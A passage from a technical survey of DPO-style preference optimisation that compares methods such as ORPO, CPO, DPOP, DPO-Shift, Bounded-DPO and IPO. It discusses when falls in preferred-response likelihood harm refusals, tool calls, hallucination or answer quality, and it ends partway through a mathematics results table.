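This balance helps to explain the results on security flaws. Starting from a model with one epoch of SFT, ORPO scored about 13.2% and DPO about 12.6%. ORPO scored higher because it could continue the SFT that the model still needed, which made it less dependent on the SFT done beforehand. After five epochs, there was less left to gain from SFT, and ORPO ended only 0.2 points above the SFT model, compared with 2.0 points for DPO.

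In 2024, Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with ORPO on UltraFeedback alone and reached 7.32 on MT-Bench. The final Zephyr model, which started from the same pretrained base but went through separate stages of SFT and DPO, scored 7.34. By this measure, ORPO did about as well with a single stage of training.

Contrastive Preference Optimization, or CPO, keeps more of DPO. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed it for machine translation, where even the human reference translations may be worse than a model's. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, its two terms in the margin would cancel. CPO makes that substitution and adds an SFT loss:

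$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\,d_\theta)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\big].$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $d_\theta=0$, the first term pushes on each response with a weight of 0.05, while the SFT term pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 1. If the software averages the SFT term over tokens, as is common, its weight for a 200-token response is only 0.005. The balance between SFT and preference learning in CPO therefore depends heavily on whether the software does this averaging, which the formula doesn't show.

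Xu, Sharaf and colleagues applied CPO to ALMA, a translation model that had already been fine-tuned. They trained only 0.1% of its parameters on 22,000 parallel sentences, and the resulting model matched or exceeded GPT-4 on several test sets.

Yuan and colleagues compared CPO with DPO on general instruction following, using UltraFeedback and the same Base and Instruct starting models as for HyPO. Each cell gives DPO's win rate followed by CPO's.

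| Start | AlpacaEval 2, controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Base | 22.6% / 13.1% | 18.5% / 11.6% | 7.9% / 6.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 35.1% / 34.9% | 31.4% / 39.9% | 15.4% / 21.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, Base | 24.3% / 22.3% | 21.9% / 24.6% | 23.0% / 12.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | 40.9% / 38.1% | 41.3% / 40.4% | 31.5% / 30.0% |

With Mistral, CPO lost to DPO on all three measures when training started from the Base model, but matched or beat it when training started from the Instruct model. We would expect the opposite if dropping the reference model and adding an SFT loss made a method less dependent on its starting model. With Llama, the gap between CPO and DPO on Arena-Hard was 10.8 points from the Base model and 1.5 from the Instruct model, though the AlpacaEval results show no such pattern.

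The lack of a reference model probably doesn't explain CPO's weaker results. SimPO has no reference model either, and in the same comparison it beat DPO on every measure from all four starting models. SimPO has no SFT loss, and it compares average log-probabilities per token, so response length matters less.

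## When a fall in preferred likelihood does harm

Researchers disagree about whether it matters that preferred responses become less likely. Some hold that preference training has worked if the model ranks good responses above bad ones and writes better answers, whatever happens to the likelihood of any particular response. Others point out that the lost probability must move to other responses, which can include bad ones.

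A preferred response of a few hundred tokens has a tiny probability both before and after DPO, so the model will almost never write it word for word. Its likelihood matters mainly as a sign of what is happening to similar responses. If $G$ is the set of acceptable responses to a prompt, the model's chance of giving an acceptable answer is

$$\pi_\theta(G|x)=\sum_{y\in G}\pi_\theta(y|x).$$

The probability of the preferred response can fall while the total probability of good responses rises. This displacement is benign if the lost probability goes to other good responses, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. In one catastrophic case, training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" shifted probability to "Yes".

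Harmful and harmless falls look the same in the log-probability of the preferred response, so someone has to check what the model now writes. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, since DPO has improved many models there despite it. They looked for harm in safety training, where responses are easy to sort into good and bad.

### Refusing unsafe prompts

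They used DPO to train two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more unsafe requests. Both models already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. For each prompt, the model in training wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals counted as preferred. When both responses were of the same type, a reward model called PairRM picked the better one, though picking at random gave similar results. They trained on 85% of the prompts and tested on the rest.

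DPO was meant to make the models refuse more often, but it made them refuse less. On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on the test prompts. The preferred responses became less likely as the loss went down, and the models complied with some requests for which they had earlier written two refusals. Safety training often involves a trade-off with helpfulness, but refusal was the only aim of this training.

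For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. Such a pair teaches the model which refusal is better, but it contains no compliant response for training to make less likely. If the pair in the first section's three-response example were two refusals and the third response were compliant, policy A would comply 89% of the time and have a lower loss than policy B.

Razin and colleagues also found harm when they trained only on pairs of two non-refusals. The preferred responses became less likely and the refusal rate fell, as it did with pairs of two refusals. Making a compliant answer to an unsafe request less likely would improve safety if the lost probability went to refusals, but here it cannot have gone mainly to them. The direction of the change in likelihood is a poor guide to safety unless one also knows what the preferred response was.

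### Filtering the pairs or adding a likelihood term

Razin and colleagues then compared three remedies. The first was to keep only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, which measure how similarly the model represents two responses. The second was to keep every pair and add a likelihood term to the DPO loss. The third was to replace the model's own responses with "gold" ones from SORRY-Bench, which a variety of models had written and humans had labelled.

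Filtering and the likelihood term both prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more. Refusals also didn't drop with the gold responses, and the preferred responses became more likely. The filter worked about as well when it kept up to 15% of the pairs, but the problem returned when it kept more.

Pairs with two responses of the same type tended to have higher scores than pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, so the filter mostly removed pairs that carried no information about whether to refuse. In this dataset, filtering by the judge's labels could have removed much the same pairs without any score. The CHES score would be more useful where such labels are unavailable. None of these runs used a random 5% of the pairs, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from training on less data. Less training could explain why refusals stopped falling,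 but it could not explain why they rose.

### Choosing a checkpoint for a tool-calling agent

A more recent experiment suggests that the likelihood of preferred responses can help developers decide when to stop training. In *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, Tang (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. The benchmark, tau2-bench, has 375 tasks covering airlines, retail, telecoms and banking.

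Tang built 161 preference pairs by comparing the agent's own successful and failed attempts at the same task. Each pair begins where the two attempts take different actions, and the successful attempt's action is the preferred response. Tang then ran DPO with 16 combinations of $\beta$, learning rate and training length. The table shows the three combinations for which the paper gives details. The preferred response's implicit reward has the same sign as its log-ratio. The accuracy column is presumably the share of pairs with a positive margin.

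| $\beta$ | Learning rate | Steps | Preferred reward | Reward margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 100 | +0.03 | 2.83 | 0.93 | Best of the 16 |
| 0.20 | $5\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | −0.28 | 3.93 | 0.91 | Banking score fell to 0.01 |
| 0.15 | $8\times10^{-6}$ | 150 | −1.16 | 5.05 | 0.94 | Severe losses on airline and retail tasks |

A developer who chose the run with the largest margin or the highest accuracy would have chosen the worst of the three. Tang concludes that, across all 16 runs, a positive preferred reward was the most useful sign of a healthy run. That makes sense for this task, because the preferred response is a correct action that the agent has already taken. If that action becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, the agent is probably forgetting something it could do.

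The evidence is thin, though. The table has only three runs, so readers cannot check whether any run with a positive reward did badly. The first two runs differ only in length, so the negative reward may be a by-product of training for too long. Choosing the smallest margin among these three would also have picked the best run. DPO raised the average score only modestly, from 0.338 to 0.355, and Tang selected the best run using the same tasks that produced the preference pairs.

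### Hallucination in vision-language models

In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that displacement is especially harmful in models that describe images. The two responses in a pair often name many of the same objects, so pushing down the likelihood of the dispreferred response can also make correct descriptions less likely. They believe the model then relies on what usually appears in text instead of on the image. Their method weakens the downward push on the dispreferred response once the margin reaches a target that grows with response length.

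The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3-Instruct were trained on about 320,000 pairs. The table gives scores on POPE, which tests whether a model claims to see objects that aren't in the image. The training curves show the preferred response's implicit reward. DPO-Shift scales down the dispreferred log-ratio by a fixed factor.

| Method | Preferred reward during training | POPE, 14B | POPE, 8B |
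|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | 88.48 | 88.80 |
| DPO | Rises, then falls to about +2 | 86.89 | 86.85 |
| IPO | Barely moves | 88.71 | 85.57 |
| DPO-Shift | Levels off at about half of ACPO's gain | 89.00 | 86.87 |
| ACPO | Rises by about 8.5 and stays there | 89.22 | 89.32 |

DPO made both models hallucinate more on this test, and ACPO made them hallucinate less. But the preferred responses under DPO finished above their starting likelihood, with an implicit reward of +2, which at $\beta=0.1$ is a log-ratio of +20. Their likelihood fell only relative to its peak, which is not displacement as Razin and colleagues define it.

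The other methods fit the explanation only loosely. IPO's preferred reward barely moved and so ended lower than DPO's, yet IPO scored nearly two points higher than DPO on the 14-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, IPO scored even worse than DPO, and DPO-Shift scored about the same as DPO. Across methods, therefore, the level of preferred likelihood doesn't predict how much a model hallucinates.

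DPO also improved some skills while hallucination got worse. On the larger model, it raised the instruction-following score from 0.480 to 0.500 and the English text-reading score from 0.456 to 0.479. Huang and colleagues used a private dataset and were testing their own method, so their results are at most a reason to check for hallucination when preferred likelihood falls during training.

### When lower likelihood goes with better answers

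Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether developers need to keep preferred responses likely at all. They trained Cohere's 7- and 35-billion-parameter Command R models using DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, trying six values of the main coefficient for each loss. During training, they tracked the log-probability of held-out preferred responses and the quality of the model's answers. To measure quality, they used a reward model to score the answers that the trained model and competitors such as GPT-3.5 Turbo gave to 433 prompts, then converted the difference in scores into a win probability.

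The win probability was highest at moderate levels of preferred likelihood. A quadratic curve fitted the results with about 25% less error than a straight line for both model sizes. The best models did not combine the highest preferred likelihood with the lowest dispreferred likelihood. Very large gaps between the two often went with worse answers, especially after the first 1,000 steps of DPO or IPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also reports over-optimisation, in which the training objective keeps improving while actual quality declines. This happened with DPO, IPO and a related loss, in models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

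Shi and colleagues attribute the benefit of a slightly lower likelihood to variety. Within each method, runs in which the preferred responses were less likely produced more varied text across prompts. The amount of training could also explain part of the pattern. Before DPO, the preferred responses are as likely as SFT made them, and the model has learned nothing from the preference pairs. As training proceeds, their likelihood may fall while the answers improve, without either change causing the other.

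Factual questions gave a different result. On NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA, two sets of short general-knowledge questions, models that gave the preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better. The trend was similar when GPT-4o graded the answers, so strict word matching didn't cause it. The difference may be because factual questions usually have one right answer, while an essay can be good in many ways.

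Shi and colleagues propose tracking the entropy of the ten most likely next tokens to tell when a fall has gone too far. Entropy measures how evenly the probability is spread among those tokens. Suppose the preferred token has a probability of 0.8 and two rivals have 0.1 each, which gives an entropy of 0.92 bits. If the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the entropy rises to 1.57 bits and the outputs become more varied. If the preferred token then drops to 0.05 and one rival rises to 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.57 bits because the probability is again concentrated on one token, now the rival.

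In their DPO and IPO runs, answers often began to get worse when entropy stopped rising and began to fall. The squeezing effect would also make entropy fall. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell. The model then chose unlikely tokens more often, which can lead to faults such as switching languages mid-answer.

They also added a likelihood term to DPO. It made little difference to quality when it had little effect on the likelihood of the preferred responses, and raising that likelihood too far could make the answers worse. On this evidence, the term adjusts the likelihood but does not in itself improve the answers. However, the evidence depends heavily on one private reward model, whose scores may not match human readers' preferences.

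### Ranking the pairs correctly

If ranking is what matters, one would expect DPO to produce models that rank responses well, and better ranking to go with better answers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that neither is reliably true. (This is a different group from the one that developed AdaDPO.)

They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which

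$$\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\ge\pi_\theta(y^-|x).$$

A positive margin is a different condition, met when the model favours the preferred response over the dispreferred one more strongly than the reference model did. Either condition can hold without the other. Most of the tested models, including Zephyr and Llama 2 Chat, had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. On AlpacaFarm, four such models ranked only 40% to 42% of pairs correctly, or 53% to 54% after a correction for length. Preferred responses are usually longer, which makes them less probable. But length doesn't explain the whole shortfall, since perfect optimisation on perfect data would typically give 93% or more even without the correction.

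The reference model accounts for much of the rest, through the premature satisfaction described in the previous section. If it favours the dispreferred response by $c$ in log-probability, DPO has corrected the ranking exactly when the loss on that pair is no more than

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c).$$

At $\beta=0.1$ and $c=10$, for example, the loss must fall from 0.693 to 0.313. When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic-HH, the model had corrected fewer than 10% of its wrong rankings by the point of lowest validation loss. DPO had mostly widened the margin on pairs that the model already ranked correctly.

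They then compared ranking accuracy with the win rate, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred to a baseline's. Both rose early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on test data was still improving. They suspect that pushing the margin too far from the reference model damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining.

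These results weaken the argument that falling likelihood is harmless as long as the ranking improves. Policy A in the first section ranks its pair correctly but still assigns 89% of its probability to other responses. An argument for ignoring likelihood must therefore be based on the quality of sampled answers alone.

### Harm without a fall

A model can lose abilities even if preferred responses stay likely. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings, using a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens and includes a likelihood term. In 447 of the 647 preference pairs, the preferred response was a long analytical answer and the rejected response was a shortened version without the figures and dates. In the other 200, the preferred response was a correct tool call and the rejected response had the wrong tool name.

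By the end of training, the log-probability per token had risen by about 0.05 for the preferred responses and fallen by about 14.2 for the dispreferred ones. Nearly all of the margin therefore came from making the dispreferred responses less likely. Yuan tested the model on three tasks of 160 questions each and averaged the results over eight training runs. The last column shows how the log-probability of the *correct test answers* changed.

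| Task | Score before | Score after | Change in points | Change in log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three facts from a passage | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −0.15 |
| Writing a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −1.04 |
| Assigning one of five labels to a question | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −1.47 |

The model lost 30 points on the labelling task, although none of the preference pairs involved labelling. The likelihood of the preferred responses did not predict this drop. Part of the drop came from the model inventing labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". These made up about 20% of its answers midway through training and 11% at the end. Over the same period, it became more likely to choose a valid label that was wrong.

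The correct test answers lost probability, so tracking them would have revealed a change, but not how much it mattered. The correct tool calls lost about 70% as much log-probability per token as the correct labels, but the tool-call score fell less than an eighth as much as the label score. The model always wrote its most likely token, and a correct token can lose a lot of probability and still be the most likely.

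The extraction task also produced a clear case of benign displacement. Partway through training, the model often wrote "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". It scored 61.6% under exact matching, but 98.8% when Yuan counted both forms as correct. A fall in the likelihood of "Item 1" would have looked like lost knowledge, even though only the wording had changed.

Yuan tested one 4-billion-parameter model, trained only 0.034% of its parameters and used artificial pairs that were easy to tell apart. Yuan did no control run without the likelihood term, so we don't know what caused the damage or whether it would have been worse without the term. The damage could have come from the strong push on the dispreferred responses, or from the likelihood term itself, which trained the model mainly on long answers that look nothing like a label.

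### Where the fall is a useful warning

A fall in the preferred response's likelihood is most informative when the prompt has few acceptable answers and the preferred response is one of them. Tool calls and short factual answers are the best examples. A correct tool call can be written in few other ways, so any probability it loses will likely go to incorrect responses. When such responses become less likely than they were under the reference model, a developer can reasonably stop training or compare the model with an earlier checkpoint.

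A fall in the likelihood of preferred refusals is a reason to sample answers to unsafe prompts straight away, particularly if many pairs contain two refusals. A refusal can be reworded in many harmless ways, so reading the sampled answers is the only way to tell whether the model has changed its wording or started to comply. Image descriptions need a similar check against the contents of the image.

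In open-ended writing, a moderate fall is a poor reason to stop training, because good answers can take many forms and the model may be moving towards other good ones. A decline in the quality of sampled responses is a better signal, and a reversal in entropy may give early warning of it. The evidence on mathematical reasoning is mixed. Many different solutions can reach the same answer, and preferred responses were slightly less likely in Yan and colleagues' best runs, but adding a likelihood term has also improved results.

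The likelihood of the preferred responses is not a reliable measure of any skill that the preference pairs don't cover. A developer who needs the model to keep labelling questions correctly, for example, has to test it on that task throughout training.

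## Changes to the loss that keep preferred responses likely

Remedies for likelihood displacement change the DPO loss in several ways. Some reward the model for keeping the preferred response likely or penalise a fall in its likelihood. Others reduce how strongly the loss lowers the likelihood of the dispreferred response, or stop training on a pair once its likelihoods have moved far enough. These remedies include AdaDPO, Gate-DPO and SquaredPO, as well as ORPO and CPO, which build SFT into the loss.

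The three policies from the first section are a quick test of any such loss. Policy A cuts the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 0.1, policy B raises it to 0.5, and policy C raises it to 0.9. The table gives each policy's loss at $\beta=0.1$ under DPO and under four altered losses, whose formulas are below.

| Loss | Reference | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.585 | 0.668 | 0.585 |
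| DPO with a likelihood term, weight 0.1 | 0.785 | 0.815 | 0.737 | 0.595 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=5$ | 0.693 | 0.951 | 0.668 | 0.585 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.75$ | 0.693 | 0.627 | 0.671 | 0.601 |
| Bounded-DPO, $\mu=0.5$ | 0.693 | 0.730 | 0.675 | 0.630 |

Three of the four altered losses rank policy A as worse than no training at all. The fourth, DPO-Shift, still ranks A above the reference and even above B, but unlike DPO, it ranks A below C.

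### Adding a likelihood term

The simplest remedy adds an SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\big].$$

Write $w$ for DPO's own weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$. A training step now pushes the preferred response up with weight $w+\alpha$ and the dispreferred one down with weight $w$, so for a single pair

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y^+|x)\approx\eta\,\big[(w+\alpha)\,\|g^+\|^2-w\;g^+\!\cdot g^-\big].$$

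The preferred response becomes less likely only if $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ exceeds $(1+\alpha/w)\,\|g^+\|^2$. In the earlier example, where the gradients had norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ was 1.2 times $\|g^+\|^2$. At $\beta=0.1$, $w$ starts at 0.05, so any $\alpha$ above 0.01 makes the preferred response more likely. The term also gains influence during training, because $\alpha$ stays fixed while $w$ shrinks as the margin grows.

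Cho and colleagues consider this growing influence dangerous. At $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, which they call common settings, the likelihood term pushes the preferred response at least ten times as hard as DPO does. They expect it to dominate training, encourage overfitting and move the model away from the reference. They also plotted the loss for a pair with reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1. It looked much like DPO's at $\alpha=0.01$ and $\alpha=0.1$, behaved well at $\alpha=1$, and became extreme at $\alpha=10$.

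That calculation assumes the term uses the log-probability of the whole response. As with CPO, averaging over tokens instead divides the term's gradient by the response's length, so a published value of $\alpha$ is hard to interpret without knowing which version the software used.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) used the averaged version in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. Their method samples several solutions to each problem, pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones, trains on the pairs, and repeats with the new model. In the first round, with Llama-2-70B-Chat on GSM8K, plain DPO raised accuracy from 55.6% to 61.8%, and DPO with the likelihood term raised it to 73.1%. SFT on the preferred solutions followed by plain DPO reached only 60.3%, so it was no substitute for the term. The log-probability of the preferred solutions fell under plain DPO and rose with the term,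 making this one of the few experiments in which the same change raised both preferred likelihood and accuracy.

Meta also added this term to the loss when training Llama 3, with a weight of 0.2, to make DPO more stable and keep the preferred responses from losing probability. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason for the term in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. They look for the policy that does best under the least favourable reward function that still fits the comparisons, and the resulting loss is the DPO loss plus an SFT loss. On this view, the term keeps the policy from relying on a reward that the data only weakly support.

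Results from 2026 are less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues, who developed HyPO, tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on Llama-3-8B after SFT on chat data. The best weight, 0.03, raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 26.1% but left the raw win rate at 21.9%. The share of pairs in which the preferred response had the higher probability rose only from 55.9% to 56.3%. HyPO with the ordinary reference model and no added margin did better on all three measures, at 28.8%, 28.5% and 60.4%.

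The best weight was probably too small to reduce displacement much. Yuan and colleagues note that at a weight of 0.5, the likelihood term was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.693. The unweighted term was therefore about 1.4, which is far too small for a whole response, so it was probably averaged over tokens. If they trained with $\beta=0.01$, as in their direct comparison of DPO and HyPO, DPO's weight started at 0.005, and the likelihood term's weight on a 200-token response was 0.00015, or 3% of that. Stronger likelihood terms gave worse answers in their sweep, but they did not report the preferred responses' log-probabilities, so the effect on likelihood is unknown.

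*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the two losses on three models, using the first version of AlpacaEval:

| Starting model | Plain DPO | DPO with a likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Instruct | 94.66 | 92.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Instruct | 91.67 | 93.52 |
| OLMo 7B, after SFT | 79.63 | 66.50 |

Adding the term lowered OLMo's score by 13 points, even though OLMo had the lowest score of the three under plain DPO and so might have been expected to benefit most from extra SFT. The comparison comes from a paper proposing a rival method, but its results for general chat agree with those of Shi and colleagues, who found that the term changed likelihood without reliably improving answers. In the GSM8K experiment, every preferred solution had reached the correct answer, so raising its likelihood was a safer goal there.

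### Penalising a fall directly

A likelihood term pushes the preferred response up even when it is already more likely than at the start. DPO-Positive, or DPOP, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, adds pressure only after a fall:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\Big(m-\lambda\max\Big\{0,\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}\Big\}\Big)\right)\right].$$

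The penalty is zero, and the loss equals DPO's, when the preferred response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference model. Below that point, the penalty subtracts $\lambda$ from the margin for each unit of log-probability the response has lost. In policy A, the response's probability falls from 0.4 to 0.1, a loss of $\ln 4=1.386$ in log-probability. At $\lambda=5$ the penalty is 6.93, which exceeds the margin of 2.30 and raises the loss to 0.951. Any $\lambda$ above 1.66 would give policy A a higher loss than the reference model.

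When the preferred response is less likely than under the reference model, the loss weights its gradient $1+\lambda$ times as heavily as the dispreferred response's. At $\lambda=5$ this factor is six, so the preferred response's likelihood keeps falling only if $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ exceeds $6\,\|g^+\|^2$.

Cho and colleagues object that DPOP still allows the preferred response to become less likely, because a large enough drop in the dispreferred response's likelihood can offset the added loss. That is true, but the drop must be very large. For policy A to match the reference model's loss at $\lambda=5$, the dispreferred response would have to become 4,096 times less likely, compared with 40 times in the original example. DPOP would also heavily penalize the declines seen in real DPO training. A pair whose two responses fell as far as the average under plain DPO in the Gate-DPO experiments would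 have a DPOP loss of about 4.5 at $\beta=0.1$, over six times its starting value.

The penalty also has no effect on responses outside the pair while the preferred response is above its reference level. Cho and colleagues report that in a toy task with four prompts and four responses to each, the dispreferred responses still dominated training under DPOP, which can make unseen responses more likely.

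### Weakening the push on the dispreferred response

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, leave the preferred response's term alone and multiply the dispreferred log-ratio by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Shift}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)\right].$$

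In the formula for the preferred response's change, $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ becomes $f\,g^+\!\cdot g^-$. The next table shows the effect of one step on the pair with gradient norms of 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, in the same units as before.

| $f$ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (DPO) | −0.20 | −2.80 | +2.60 |
| 0.95 | −0.14 | −2.60 | +2.46 |
| 0.75 | +0.10 | −1.80 | +1.90 |
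| 0.5 | +0.40 | −0.80 | +1.20 |

A smaller $f$ protects the preferred response but slows the growth of the margin. Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off arises whenever $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is positive but smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$. They checked both conditions on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B after SFT. The inner product was positive for 71.4% of test pairs and smaller than $\|g^-\|^2$ for 81.7%.

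The theorem compares a DPO-Shift step with a DPO step, so it doesn't guarantee that the preferred response will become more likely than before. In the example, its likelihood still falls at $f=0.95$, and the likelihood of preferred responses also fell under DPO-Shift in the Gate-DPO experiments.

Over a long training run, even a value of $f$ close to 1 can matter. If both responses lose the same amount of log-probability, the DPO loss stays the same. Under DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$, a fall of 100 in both log-probabilities reduces the margin by 5. With $f$ above 1, a joint fall would lower the loss. Yang and colleagues tried $f=1.05$ on Llama-3-8B, and the model soon produced unreadable text.

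Yang and colleagues measured likelihood using perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on held-out preferred responses. Perplexity was 4.475 for DPO-Shift at $f=0.95$ and 18.996 for DPO, so a typical token was about four times as likely under DPO-Shift. They give no figure for the SFT model, but Yuan and colleagues' results for a similarly trained Llama model imply a per-token loss of about 1.4, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 4. If Yang and colleagues' SFT model was similar, DPO-Shift kept preferred responses roughly as likely as they were after SFT, while DPO made them much less likely.

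The effect on answers was much smaller. These are some of the MT-Bench scores (out of 10), with GPT-4o as the judge:

| $f$ | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.118 | 6.150 |
| 0.6 | 6.169 | 6.331 |
| 0.7 | 6.500 | 6.581 |
| 0.8 | 6.731 | 6.869 |
| 0.9 | 6.738 | 6.725 |
| 0.95 | 6.444 | 6.875 |
| 1 (DPO) | 6.513 | 6.875 |

The values of $f$ that kept preferred responses most likely gave the worst scores. At 0.8 and above, scores did not differ consistently from DPO's. Yang and colleagues also tried changing $f$ gradually during training, and across all their settings DPO-Shift beat DPO in 10 of 32 comparisons. DPO-Shift did better in a separate win-rate test, but they told the judge to consider how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours a model trained to keep such answers likely.

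Setting $f$ to zero would remove the downward push entirely, but it would also remove most of what makes DPO different from SFT. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compares the two methods on a model with only two possible responses. SFT lowers the dispreferred response only because the probabilities must add up to one. This effect shrinks with the square of the dispreferred response's probability, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to the probability itself. At $\beta=0.1$ and a margin near zero, DPO suppresses the dispreferred response faster than SFT does once its probability is below about 0.05.

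Bounded-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, keeps the downward push at first and lets it fade. It replaces the trained model's probability for the dispreferred response with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. With $x_1$ and $x_2$ again standing for the two responses' probabilities divided by their reference probabilities, and $\mu$ for the trained model's share of the mixture, the loss is

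$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BDPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{x_1}{\mu x_2+1-\mu}\Big)\Big].$$

However unlikely the dispreferred response becomes, the denominator stays above $1-\mu$. At $\mu=0.5$, suppressing that response can add at most $\ln 2=0.69$ to the margin, so any further gain has to come from the preferred response. The gradient reflects this. Bounded-DPO multiplies the push on the dispreferred log-probability by

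$$\frac{\mu x_2}{\mu x_2+1-\mu},$$

which is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.01 once the response is a hundred times less likely. Gate-DPO does something similar, but its gate depends on how likely the response is now, whereas this factor depends on how far it has fallen.

Cho and colleagues also prove that if the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then $x_1\ge\mu x_2+1-\mu$, so the preferred response keeps at least a fraction $1-\mu$ of its reference probability. At $\mu=0.5$, its log-probability can fall by at most 0.69, which is a very strict limit for a long response. The proof covers only a dataset with a single pair. When many pairs share the same weights, the average loss can fall while the loss on some pairs rises, and the bound doesn't apply to those pairs. Cho and colleagues report that the method outperforms DPO, DPOP and the likelihood term.

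### Giving the margin or the log-ratios a target

IPO gives the margin a finite target by replacing DPO's loss with a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(m-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big].$$

At $\tau=0.1$, for example, IPO's target margin is 5, and training pushes the margin back down if it exceeds that. Xu and colleagues solve for the margin over time in their two-response model and find that it approaches the target exponentially under IPO but grows without limit under DPO, logarithmically with training time.

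Wrong labels change this. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is flipped, DPO's margin settles at

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

which is about 29 at $\beta=0.1$ with 5% of the labels wrong. Noisy data therefore give DPO a target too, if a distant one. Xu and colleagues report the predicted patterns in five model families, after fitting one parameter to connect the theory to real training.

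Their model can't represent likelihood displacement, though, because when two responses share all the probability, a growing margin always makes the preferred one more likely. In a real model, IPO limits displacement only indirectly, by stopping the margin's growth sooner. Its loss depends only on the margin, so policies A and C have the same loss, and until the margin reaches its target, the gradient points in the same direction as DPO's. Razin and colleagues saw preferred responses become less likely under IPO too.

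Cal-DPO, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2024, sets a target for each response separately. With $r^+$ and $r^-$ for the two log-ratios, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log\sigma(r^+-r^-)+\Big(r^+-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(r^-+\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

At $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response should gain 5 in log-probability and the dispreferred one should lose 5. The further the preferred response falls below its target, the harder the loss pushes it back up. For a 200-token response, a gain of 5 makes each token only about 2.5% more likely on average.

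In *BPO*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared several of these losses on mathematics. Their method replaces the margin with the smaller of $r^+$ and $-a\,r^-$, where $a$ is a constant no greater than 1, so at each step the loss acts only on the response whose term is smaller. The implicit reward of the preferred responses dropped below zero under DPO, but stayed positive and kept rising under BPO.

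Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on pairs of its own correct and incorrect solutions. The average covers five tests, three of which appear separately in the table. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the table gives the number solved.

| | Average | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.0% | 7 | 66.4% | 13.2% |
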